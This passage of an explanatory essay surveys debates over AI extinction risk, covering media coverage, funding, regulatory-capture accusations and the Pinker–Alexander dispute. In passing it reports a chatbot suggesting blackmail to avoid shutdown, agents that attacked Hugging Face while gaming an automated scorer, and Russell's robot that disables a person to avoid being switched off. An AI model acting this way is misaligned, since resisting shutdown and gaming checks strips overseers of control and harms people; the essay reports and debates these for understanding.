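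Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a better summary than their title. People in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read. Hoes does not seem to have favoured the advocates, since she referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result on social media. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, written from the advocates' side, welcomes the finding but calls that phrase "totally inappropriate".

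Reading five headlines on a screen is little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Ratings are also a problem, because someone filling in a questionnaire can give every danger a ten. Distraction matters most where people have to choose, because a front page has room for one lead story and a foundation can spend a grant only once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individual readers, but leaves open how extinction talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

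### Newsrooms, legislators and funders

News coverage of AI's harms dealt with societal and legal risks far more often than with extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported a negative effect of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered risks to society such as job loss and political deception, 32.9% covered legal risks and rights, including privacy and discrimination, and 7.24% covered existential risks. The share covering existential risks was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

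Environmental harm appeared in only 1.86%, so critics concerned about data centres' energy and water use can fairly complain that extinction got nearly four times the coverage. The figures are approximate because GPT-4o did most of the sorting, and paywalls and dead links blocked access to about three-quarters of the selected articles. A snapshot also can't show what the newspapers would have printed if nobody had warned of extinction.

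American politicians also kept working on present harms after the extinction warnings. President Biden's executive order on AI came out in October 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, and covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. In California in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk, partly because he thought it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models.

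The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. That's a sensible reason for an international summit to concentrate on global dangers, but national leaders have little time for AI, and theirs is the kind of scarce attention the critics have in mind.

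In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its previous large grant to the group, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. The foundation also renewed its support for the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded. On 1 November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take a year or more to change direction, so their 2023 grants may reflect their priorities in 2022.

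Swoboda and colleagues also rely on Google searches from 2023. Interest in most of the best-known AI ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose after the burst of extinction coverage that spring, and several of the researchers gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a regression that adjusts for general interest in AI, searches about existential risk had no clear effect on searches for most topics. The exceptions were copyright, where a rise of one standard deviation in existential risk searches was associated with a 0.3 fall, and the Algorithmic Justice League, where it was associated with a 0.3 rise. The regression treats all other influences as unrelated to one another, which can't be right, since a single news story can lead people to look up several of these topics at once.

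Follower counts are an even weaker measure, because a critic can gain followers by saying on television that extinction is a distraction without anybody learning much about wage theft. The figures also stop in 2023, and the person who assembled them, who works in AI governance and is closer to the advocates than to their critics, called each strand of evidence weak on its own.

Better data might not end the argument, because the two sides disagree about how much attention extinction deserves. Taking a little attention from other problems is worthwhile if the risk really is 10%. But if the risk is practically zero, as Bender thinks, any time a minister spends on it is wasted, even if that time would otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI.

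### Fear as advertising

The accusation that extinction warnings serve AI companies starts from the idea that a machine capable of ending the world must also be worth a lot of money. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to steer regulation. Ball argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, so successfully that the men themselves now seem to believe it. This version is subtler because it doesn't require anyone to lie. Ball also sees less difference than most people do between boosters and doomers, since both proclaim the technology's awesome power.

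A talk by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, shows why people suspect that warnings about AI serve AI companies. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, compares humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. He says that the model Anthropic launched the month before is "excellent at coding". In the next paragraph he reports that the model sometimes acts as though it knows it is a tool, and says he is sure that it "is coming to life". These claims make strong advertising. But Clark also says that AI developers can't quite get their systems to behave appropriately, which companies don't usually tell prospective customers.

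The timing of some warnings also looks bad. Anthropic announced $450 million of new investment on 23 May 2023, and a week later Amodei, Altman and other company heads signed the statement on extinction. Altman has since compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, and in January 2026 Amodei wrote that "humanity needs to wake up", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. These warnings have not visibly put customers off. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025.

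Early warnings helped create the companies. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met one of DeepMind's founders at an event it held. Jaan Tallinn, one of the most important donors to work on AI risk, invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon", and co-founded OpenAI the next year. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Advocates have every reason to find this history embarrassing, because it shows that frightening people about a technology can make some of them want to build it first. That is a serious objection to issuing such warnings, but it isn't evidence that anyone invented them to sell a product.

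The order of events makes it unlikely that AI companies invented the extinction story. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines and so leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Ball traces the theme back to *Frankenstein* and to Karel Čapek's 1920 play about robots that wipe out humanity. His point is that this tradition has made audiences gullible. That may be so, but it also means that the story is older than the companies.

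Some of the people who give these warnings have given up jobs or risked money to do so. Hinton left Google to speak freely. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. That summer, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning the authorities about safety risks. A company that wanted its staff to spread alarm would be unlikely to do that. Tenbarge notes that Coxon reportedly spent only about six weeks at Anthropic, or at most a few months. His short stay is a reason to wonder how much he saw there, but not a reason to think he was promoting a company he had just accused of gambling with people's lives.

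By April 2026 OpenAI had evidently decided that alarm was bad for business. After the attack on Altman's house, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was irresponsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer lists him among the industry insiders who blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". He also wanted industry leaders to tone down their language, according to *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026). Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* objected that executives who had used fear as a sales tactic were now telling everybody to calm down. That is inconsistent, but companies don't usually try to stop advertising that works. The most likely explanation is that talk which impressed investors in 2023 was frightening voters by 2026.

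None of this settles whether the warnings are true. A firm that builds flood defences profits when people expect a flood, but a flood may still come. People who can't inspect the river should give the firm's word little weight, because it has a reason to warn them either way, and should listen instead to people who gain nothing from the warning. For AI, that means giving less weight to chief executives and more to those who resigned, or to the mostly academic researchers who gave similar answers in the 2024 survey.

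Reassurances about AI deserve the same skepticism when they come from people with a financial interest. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AI leaders who spread "doomsday narratives" must have "ulterior reasons", as Fortune reported. Nvidia sells chips to those leaders' companies and would lose a great deal of money if AI development slowed.

### Sacks, Anthropic and regulatory capture

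"Regulatory capture" originally described an industry gaining control of the agency meant to supervise it. In arguments about AI, it usually means that a large company asks for rules that it can afford to follow but its smaller rivals can't. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, made this accusation on 14 October 2025 in reply to Clark's talk. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

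Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, soon joined the quarrel, calling Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that Anthropic's real agenda was to bring in "Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states such as California, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

Amodei answered in a statement that didn't mention Sacks. The California law that Anthropic had supported, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with annual revenue under $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company would have preferred a single national standard to differing state laws. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but so did nearly every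 senator in the end, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Amodei has the stronger argument. The capture Sacks described would burden small companies, and SB 53 exempts them. A more careful critic could say that the law helps Anthropic against its large rivals, because Anthropic already published such protocols and the others now have to match it. Sacks could also have quoted Clark's remark that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which sounds calculating. But Clark went on to recommend that the public force AI companies, including his own, to release data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

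The capture charge is stronger when it concerns open models, which anyone can download and run for free. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start Google's deep-learning research and now invests in AI start-ups, makes this charge in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he disagrees with them. But he accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous to block open-source competitors, and compares them with oil companies that, he says, spent years making people afraid of nuclear power.

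Some of the rules that advocates have proposed would have had this effect. The threshold that The Future Society suggested in 2023 would have covered Llama 2, and a developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A company that sells access to a closed model would have gained from such a rule even if it hadn't lobbied for it. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between people who sincerely support a rule and people who profit from it "bootleggers and Baptists", after the smugglers and preachers who both favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. So it makes sense to examine each proposed rule for its effect on competition, even if one trusts the people proposing it.

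OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the strict California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed. Their opposition is evidence against the claim that large AI companies use extinction warnings to obtain regulation.

### The money behind both messages

In November 2025 Sacks extended his accusation from one company to the whole movement, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks supported his claim with a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

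The donors did give the billion dollars, but it went to efforts to study or reduce existential risk, which include technical research as well as publicity. China and the United States differ in too many ways for the poll to show what effect the donations had. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation and by far the largest donor, replied that much of its work promotes scientific progress and that it supports nonpartisan efforts to manage AI's risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which the billionaires don't talk about. He added that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

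For about a decade, most of this money went towards persuading elite institutions, but advocates have more recently begun paying to reach a mass audience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects by online creators and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators on condition that 60% of what they made during it dealt with AI's effects on society. Eligible topics included workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

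Some of the results come close to what critics mean by selling fear. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. Sponsorship does not seem to guarantee agreement, though. Hank Green, the host who worked with ControlAI, says he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

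Ng has a different complaint about the publicity. He describes a large British study that tested which messages alarm people most. Extinction did badly, warfare and the environment did better, and job loss and harm to children moved people to act. He therefore expects campaigners to switch to the more effective subjects, whatever they privately fear. His objection is almost the reverse of Bender's, since he accuses campaigners of talking about present harms too much. Both objections could be true of different groups, but a campaigner might struggle to find a subject that satisfies both critics.

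The industry seeks political influence mainly through super PACs, American campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't co-ordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The Future of Life Institute's budget for creators, at $100,000 a month, would take over 80 years to total $100 million. Meta has also put money into super PACs, and Sacks started one in 2026. The Inquirer reports that the industry's committees call the safety movement "doomers" and accuse it of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic.

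Before he joined OpenAI, Lehane set up Fairshake, the super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used to help defeat candidates hostile to it in 2024. According to Lapowsky in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, he is now using the same tactics for AI. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* acknowledged that companies building AI have a responsibility to be clear about their positions and how they advocate for them. Anthropic also gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That donation makes it harder to describe the contest as one between advocates and the industry.

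Kokotajlo denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he told the Inquirer that he sees a real risk of many advocates being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy works on fairness and accountability, thinks the money on both sides has led policymakers to treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, at a time when they need to pay more attention to AI's effects on civil rights.

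## Do advocates misdescribe the people who disagree with them?

Sceptics often complain that advocates describe opponents who don't exist. They especially object to being told that they see no risk in AI, think it will stop improving, haven't understood the arguments, or are protecting their own interests. Advocates have said each of these things about some sceptics, and whether they were right depends a good deal on which sceptic they meant.

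The advocates' opponents disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with the advocates. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has argued against extinction scenarios since at least 2015. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now runs his own AI company. Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025 and publishes the newsletter Hyperdimensional. In their 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan look for a position between people who expect superintelligence to transform everything and people who would leave things as they are.

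### "They see no risk"

Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wrote in Time in 2023 that the most influential responses to the danger from AI were "denial, mockery, and resignation". "Denial" is a fair word for the view that extinction is impossible, but it also suggests that sceptics think AI is safe, which hardly any prominent sceptic does.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most doom scenarios preposterous, but he does so under a subheading that describes the dangers of AI as real. According to a summary of the letter on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and think making society more resilient is the most neglected defence against its risks. Dean Ball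 put his p(doom) at 0.01% in a debate on Shapira's show in November 2025, yet the Action Plan he helped to write includes a directive for the government to test advanced models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) responded to a television interview in which Jacob Coxon said that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus thinks viewers needn't worry about that, but that AI is already doing harm and the focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. He tried to be fair to Coxon. He complained that people had spread lies about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, and thought it absurd to call Coxon an entry-level employee when he had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

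LeCun comes closer to the description. When the Wall Street Journal asked him in 2024 whether AI would soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S." He does fear that a few companies will end up controlling AI, and he has told advocates that their campaign would help bring this about. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, the Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan put the chance of extinction by AI on a par with that of aliens landing tomorrow, but even he wouldn't categorically rule out extinction.

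Some of the confusion comes from the advocates' vocabulary. They often say "AI risk" when they mean existential risk, so when they say that Kaplan dismisses AI risk, they are right in their own sense of the term but mislead everyone who understands it more broadly. Sceptics' public statements also don't show how much they would give up to reduce the dangers they acknowledge. An advocate could reasonably ask Pinker which AI products he would delay because of bioterrorism, and for how long.

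### "They think AI will stop improving"

Alexander accuses Pinker of this in his open letter of October 2026. He writes that with each new version of GPT, Pinker seems to have "believed it was implausible that AI would get more intelligent".

Alexander traces Pinker's doubts to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In June 2022, both men took part in an email debate about scaling, which means improving language models by making them larger and training them on more text. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker, Marcus and two others were more impressed by its blunders. For example, GPT-3 could fail to say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander expected larger models to get over this sort of problem, and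 Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. Alexander points out that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations that describe flowing fluids.

In February 2023 Pinker told the Harvard Gazette that he had asked ChatGPT about Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m. It couldn't tell him whether she was alive at noon, though later chatbots can. Alexander also quotes him saying in 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". That is a weaker claim than doubting that AI would improve at all, so Alexander's summary goes beyond this quotation. Still, Pinker did treat specific failures as signs of a lasting weakness, and most of those failures lasted only a year or two. According to IT之家, he now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

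Other sceptics have made similar mistakes. In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. OpenAI's chatbots were getting this right within about a year. Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. His prediction that GPT-4 would still confidently make things up was more accurate. Douglas Hofstadter, who had been on the sceptical side of the 2022 email debate, said publicly in 2023 that the progress had overturned his beliefs and that he found it terrifying.

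More systematic evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters were also much less worried that AI would cause extinction by 2100, giving it a median chance of 0.38% against the specialists' 3%. But the institute found no clear relationship between individual forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their views about long-term risk, so the superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress does not show that they also underestimated the danger.

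The sceptics' record is a good reason to distrust their claims that AI will never do some particular thing. It is much weaker evidence about whether a capable AI would turn against people, because that is a question about the AI's behaviour rather than its abilities.

The claim that sceptics think AI will stop improving is mostly out of date in late 2026. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will take much longer to change, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence must follow. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that AI was an intellectual exercise for him in 2023 and sadly no longer is. Kaplan has argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. LeCun thinks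 language models are a dead end, but he expects machines to surpass people eventually by another route. Advocates who leave out that expectation turn his criticism of one method into a claim about AI as a whole.

The description does fit some people. The journalist Andrew Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, thinks AI threatens civilisation but won't become a superhuman intelligence. He relies on the argument that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, works only in small, closed worlds such as video games. This argument was respectable for years, but it is hard to maintain now that agents trained partly in this way have attacked Hugging Face.

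### "They haven't understood the arguments"

Some advocates think that anyone who followed their reasoning would agree with them. In *Why Can’t We Just Tell it to Behave?*, Claire Berlinski describes a friendly argument with Dan, who is confident that engineers can build guardrails that work. She suspects that he "deliberately refuses to grasp my point" because he finds an idea threatening. The remark is an aside between friends and may be true of Dan, but he has no good way to answer it, because any further disagreement will look like more refusal.

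Sceptics sometimes admit that a criticism of them is accurate. The political writer Richard Hanania acknowledged that he could have read everything on the subject before writing about it, but he thought it more efficient to publish half-developed thoughts and learn from the replies.

Severin Field tested the explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) by surveying 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety ideas, the objections they accepted and their reactions to the main arguments. The experts fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. The least worried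 experts were the least familiar with such concepts.

That is the best evidence for the advocates' explanation, and it counts against the assumption that AI experts have all weighed the case for extinction and rejected it. But it doesn't show that reading the case would change their minds. People who find a danger plausible have more reason to read about it, so the worry may come before the familiarity. An expert can also have considered the idea without knowing its name. And unfamiliar experts were not necessarily dismissive, since 78% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the larger 2024 survey that Alexander cites, 72% of researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

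A study in which reading and discussion changed people's estimates would be more persuasive, but the available results suggest that they do little to narrow disagreement. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had months to read each other's arguments and a financial incentive to write persuasive ones, but the superforecasters and the specialists stayed far apart. In a smaller follow-up published in 2024, eleven worried participants and eleven sceptics discussed AI for about two months, and their estimates barely converged.

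Several well-known sceptics know the arguments. The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky at book length in 2008 and remained unconvinced. Aaronson, who spent two years working on safety at OpenAI, writes in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that his friends kept asking why he wasn't more afraid. He considered whether he was an academic conformist who feared sounding strange, but rejected that explanation because he had published far riskier opinions. The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights* is by a former doomer who now thinks that AGI will need a very different kind of algorithm from a language model. It works through readers' objections to this view one at a time.

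It is also unclear which arguments a sceptic has to understand. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say they want to engage with their critics but can find no standard argument or single text that unites the AI safety community. When they asked for empirical evidence, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Yudkowsky had anticipated this demand in his early essays. That may be right, but a critic who answers one version of the case and is then told that the real one is elsewhere will eventually stop looking for it.

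Advocates can avoid misdescribing their critics by stating the opposing case before they answer it. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) does this with Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who had mocked the whole subject. It first sets out his main worry, that fear of distant dangers might draw effort away from preventing near-term misuse, and then considers whether he is right about superintelligence.

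### "They have something to gain"

Johnston attributes much of the backlash after Coxon's resignation to industry insiders and political groups with "less-than-pure motivations". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander suggests something similar about LeCun. He notes that Hinton and Bengio, two of the three "godfathers of AI", are alarmed, then adds in parentheses that LeCun, the third, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Since Alexander wrote the essay to show that money doesn't explain what advocates believe, it would have been more consistent to give LeCun the same benefit of the doubt, or at least to make the accusation openly.

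LeCun does have a financial interest. Alexander can show that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Amodei worked in technology. LeCun has no similar record, because he joined Facebook that December and made most of his public arguments about extinction afterwards. But his financial interest would explain his position much less well than his arguments do. His company is betting on an alternative to language models, so if he only wanted to protect it, he might welcome government restrictions on them.

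Barnett and colleagues also have a stake, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They open their essay by complaining that critics say automating work will destroy the world. Their stake is relevant, but it doesn't determine whether their arguments are good.

The other test cases fit the description badly. Pinker doesn't run an AI company. Much of his reputation rests on the claim that the world is getting better, which could make him slow to accept bad news, but campaigners who have built careers on the danger could be similarly slow to accept good news. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book about exaggerated claims for AI, so they are unlikely to be speaking for the industry. Dean Ball's latest stand favoured AI companies, since he objected to government action against them, but it put him at odds with an administration he used to work for.

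### Pinker and Alexander, September to November 2026

On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, "anywhere, anytime". He wrote that Pinker had spent enough time calling advocates paranoid and preposterous, and should defend his position against someone who would push back. In another post that day, he said Pinker's main contribution to public discussion had been making or promoting personal attacks, such as suggestions that advocates feared AI only because they were male, or that their "unconventional lifestyles" made them untrustworthy.

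Pinker refused the challenge six days later in Quillette. He compared it to a duel and said that he would fire into the ground. He considered debates in front of a voting audience a spectator sport that reduced a complex issue to two sides and rewarded zingers. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and denied ever having criticised him by name. He stood by "preposterous" as a description of scenarios rather than people.

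Pinker's letter was gracious, but it answered a slightly different complaint. Alexander had accused him of making personal attacks or boosting other people's, and Pinker's denial that he had insulted Alexander doesn't address the boosting. But Alexander had also accused him of using "every other dirty attack he can think of", which is indefensible as a literal description of Pinker's conduct.

Alexander's open letter followed on 6 October. He conceded that live debates are bad for finding the truth and said he hadn't proposed one for that purpose. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. He then answered the four arguments in Pinker's letter in order, quoting the first at length before responding to it. Quoting an opponent this way is the simplest protection against caricature, although Alexander's jokes about duelling and talk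 of dishonour may have made it harder for Pinker to notice that he was doing it.

Pinker's long reply, published on 23 November, began with the grisliest passage of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander had helped to write. Pinker said that Alexander had put the probability of extinction between one in five and one in three, and both figures come from Alexander's own posts. He then observed that Alexander had given no dates, but that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the authors' "modal (most likely) year", and he mentioned that their medians were later. A reader could easily take this to mean the most likely year for the end of the world. It referred to the arrival of very advanced AI, and the massacre Pinker had quoted takes place in mid-2030.

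In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins (2026) scored the dispute between Alexander and Pinker in Rand's voice, with Pinker winning by two and a half points to one. The piece is satire, but Robbins sensibly observes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, and disagree about what sort of thing it is.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

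Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism suited to some problems and not others, and that however clever it is, it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. He thinks doom scenarios leave out both points because they treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals, through dull and clever people, to a machine with "perfect omniscience".

Alexander replies that his argument needs only a more modest claim, that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and eventually one will be more intelligent than people. He accepts that AI may be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others for a while, but if it keeps improving, he argues, it should surpass people even at its weakest tasks. He cites a 2017 spoof paper by Garfinkel and others, which "proves" that machines can never be larger than humans because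 size has many dimensions. A snake is long but thin, and a bubble has a large surface but contains almost nothing, yet a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

He also defends a stronger claim, that mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats and other animals. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores.

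Pinker's version of this view is partly fair. Alexander does put animals, people and language models on roughly a single scale, a way of thinking that Hanania suggested to Pinker people had been primed for by arguments about IQ. But Alexander doesn't believe in omniscient machines, and in *AI 2027* even superhuman AI researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. The charge of believing in omniscience fits some of Yudkowsky's early writing much better. In a 2008 essay, he claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

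Alexander's version of Pinker has a different flaw. Alexander treats the evidence for *g* as a problem for Pinker, who has written about it approvingly. In the 2022 debate with Aaronson, Pinker accepted *g* as a real measurement but compared it to horsepower, a useful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. More studies of rats won't settle whether *g* explains intelligence. Pinker can also accept that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 at everything. But he needs to name something important that better AI will still be unable to do, and his examples so far have not held up.

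His point about experiments still holds. An AI could be better than every scientist at every mental task and still have to wait for cells to grow. Some catastrophes may therefore take longer than in the stories, which would give people more time to notice, but this is a weak reason to think they can't happen.

### Do doom scenarios assume a drive to dominate?

Pinker has made this objection for more than a decade. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he wrote that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors". He argues that evolution gave some animals, and many men, a taste for dominance, but engineers design AI for other purposes, so he sees no reason for AI to share that taste. According to IT之家, he repeated in September that scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser rest on confusing intelligence with the desire to dominate. LeCun agrees. In a 2019 article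 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination any more than horns do.

Advocates mostly accept that intelligence doesn't bring a lust for power, but they argue that power is useful for nearly any goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this argument to LeCun in a 2019 online discussion, using the example of a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can disable that person first, then the best plan for getting the coffee includes disabling the person, even though the robot feels no hatred and has no survival instinct. LeCun understood the argument and replied that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very stupid engineers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards.

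The scenario that Alexander co-wrote follows the same logic. Its AI kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment" to its factories and solar panels, in words Pinker himself quotes, so it is unfair to say the scenario depends on a drive to dominate. The mistake is understandable, since advocates constantly talk about AI "takeover" and their stories often read like accounts of a conquest, but it persists. Michael Shermer (2026) hosted Pinker on 27 November for *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, and the programme notes include the question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, to which an advocate could answer no and be just as worried.

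Pinker's critics also exaggerate when they say that he has never considered the other version. *Enlightenment Now* replies separately to the paperclip story. It argues that the story assumes engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it. It adds that the machine would have to be clever enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what people meant by their instructions.

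Alexander complains that Pinker attributes the fear to advocates being male. This looks like a distorted version of the dominance argument, though it has some basis. In 2015 Pinker wrote that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and found it telling that so few technological prophets imagined AI developing along female lines. He was commenting on the prophets as well as their theory. But he also argued that machines needn't want power, and "we're only scared of AI because we're male" leaves that argument out.

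Events in 2026 weakened both parts of Pinker's reply to the paperclip story. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to satisfy an automated scorer, and no one has suggested that they sought power over people. They were capable enough to break into two companies but still misjudged what the scorer would check. As for the engineers, Pinker now says, according to IT之家's summary, that he did not expect AI companies to release their products so recklessly. He finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race come from the group that warned about the danger. That is a fair point, but his 2018 argument depended on AI developers being more careful than this.

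## How do advocates respond when told they have caricatured an opponent?

AI risk advocates misdescribe both sceptics and one another. In April 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, posted an unflattering summary of what some other advocates believe. Scott Alexander called it untrue. Buck Shlegeris called most of the summary a straw man, but thought Alexander's answer was inaccurate too. Bensinger and Alexander each eventually retracted something. All three think AI could cause a catastrophe, so none of them could blame the dispute on another's failure to see the danger.

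### Bensinger's three points

Someone had asked Bensinger what effective altruists had done badly about AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has supplied much of the money and staff for work on AI risk. Bensinger singled out "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning Dario Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. He set out their views in three points, written largely as if they were speaking:

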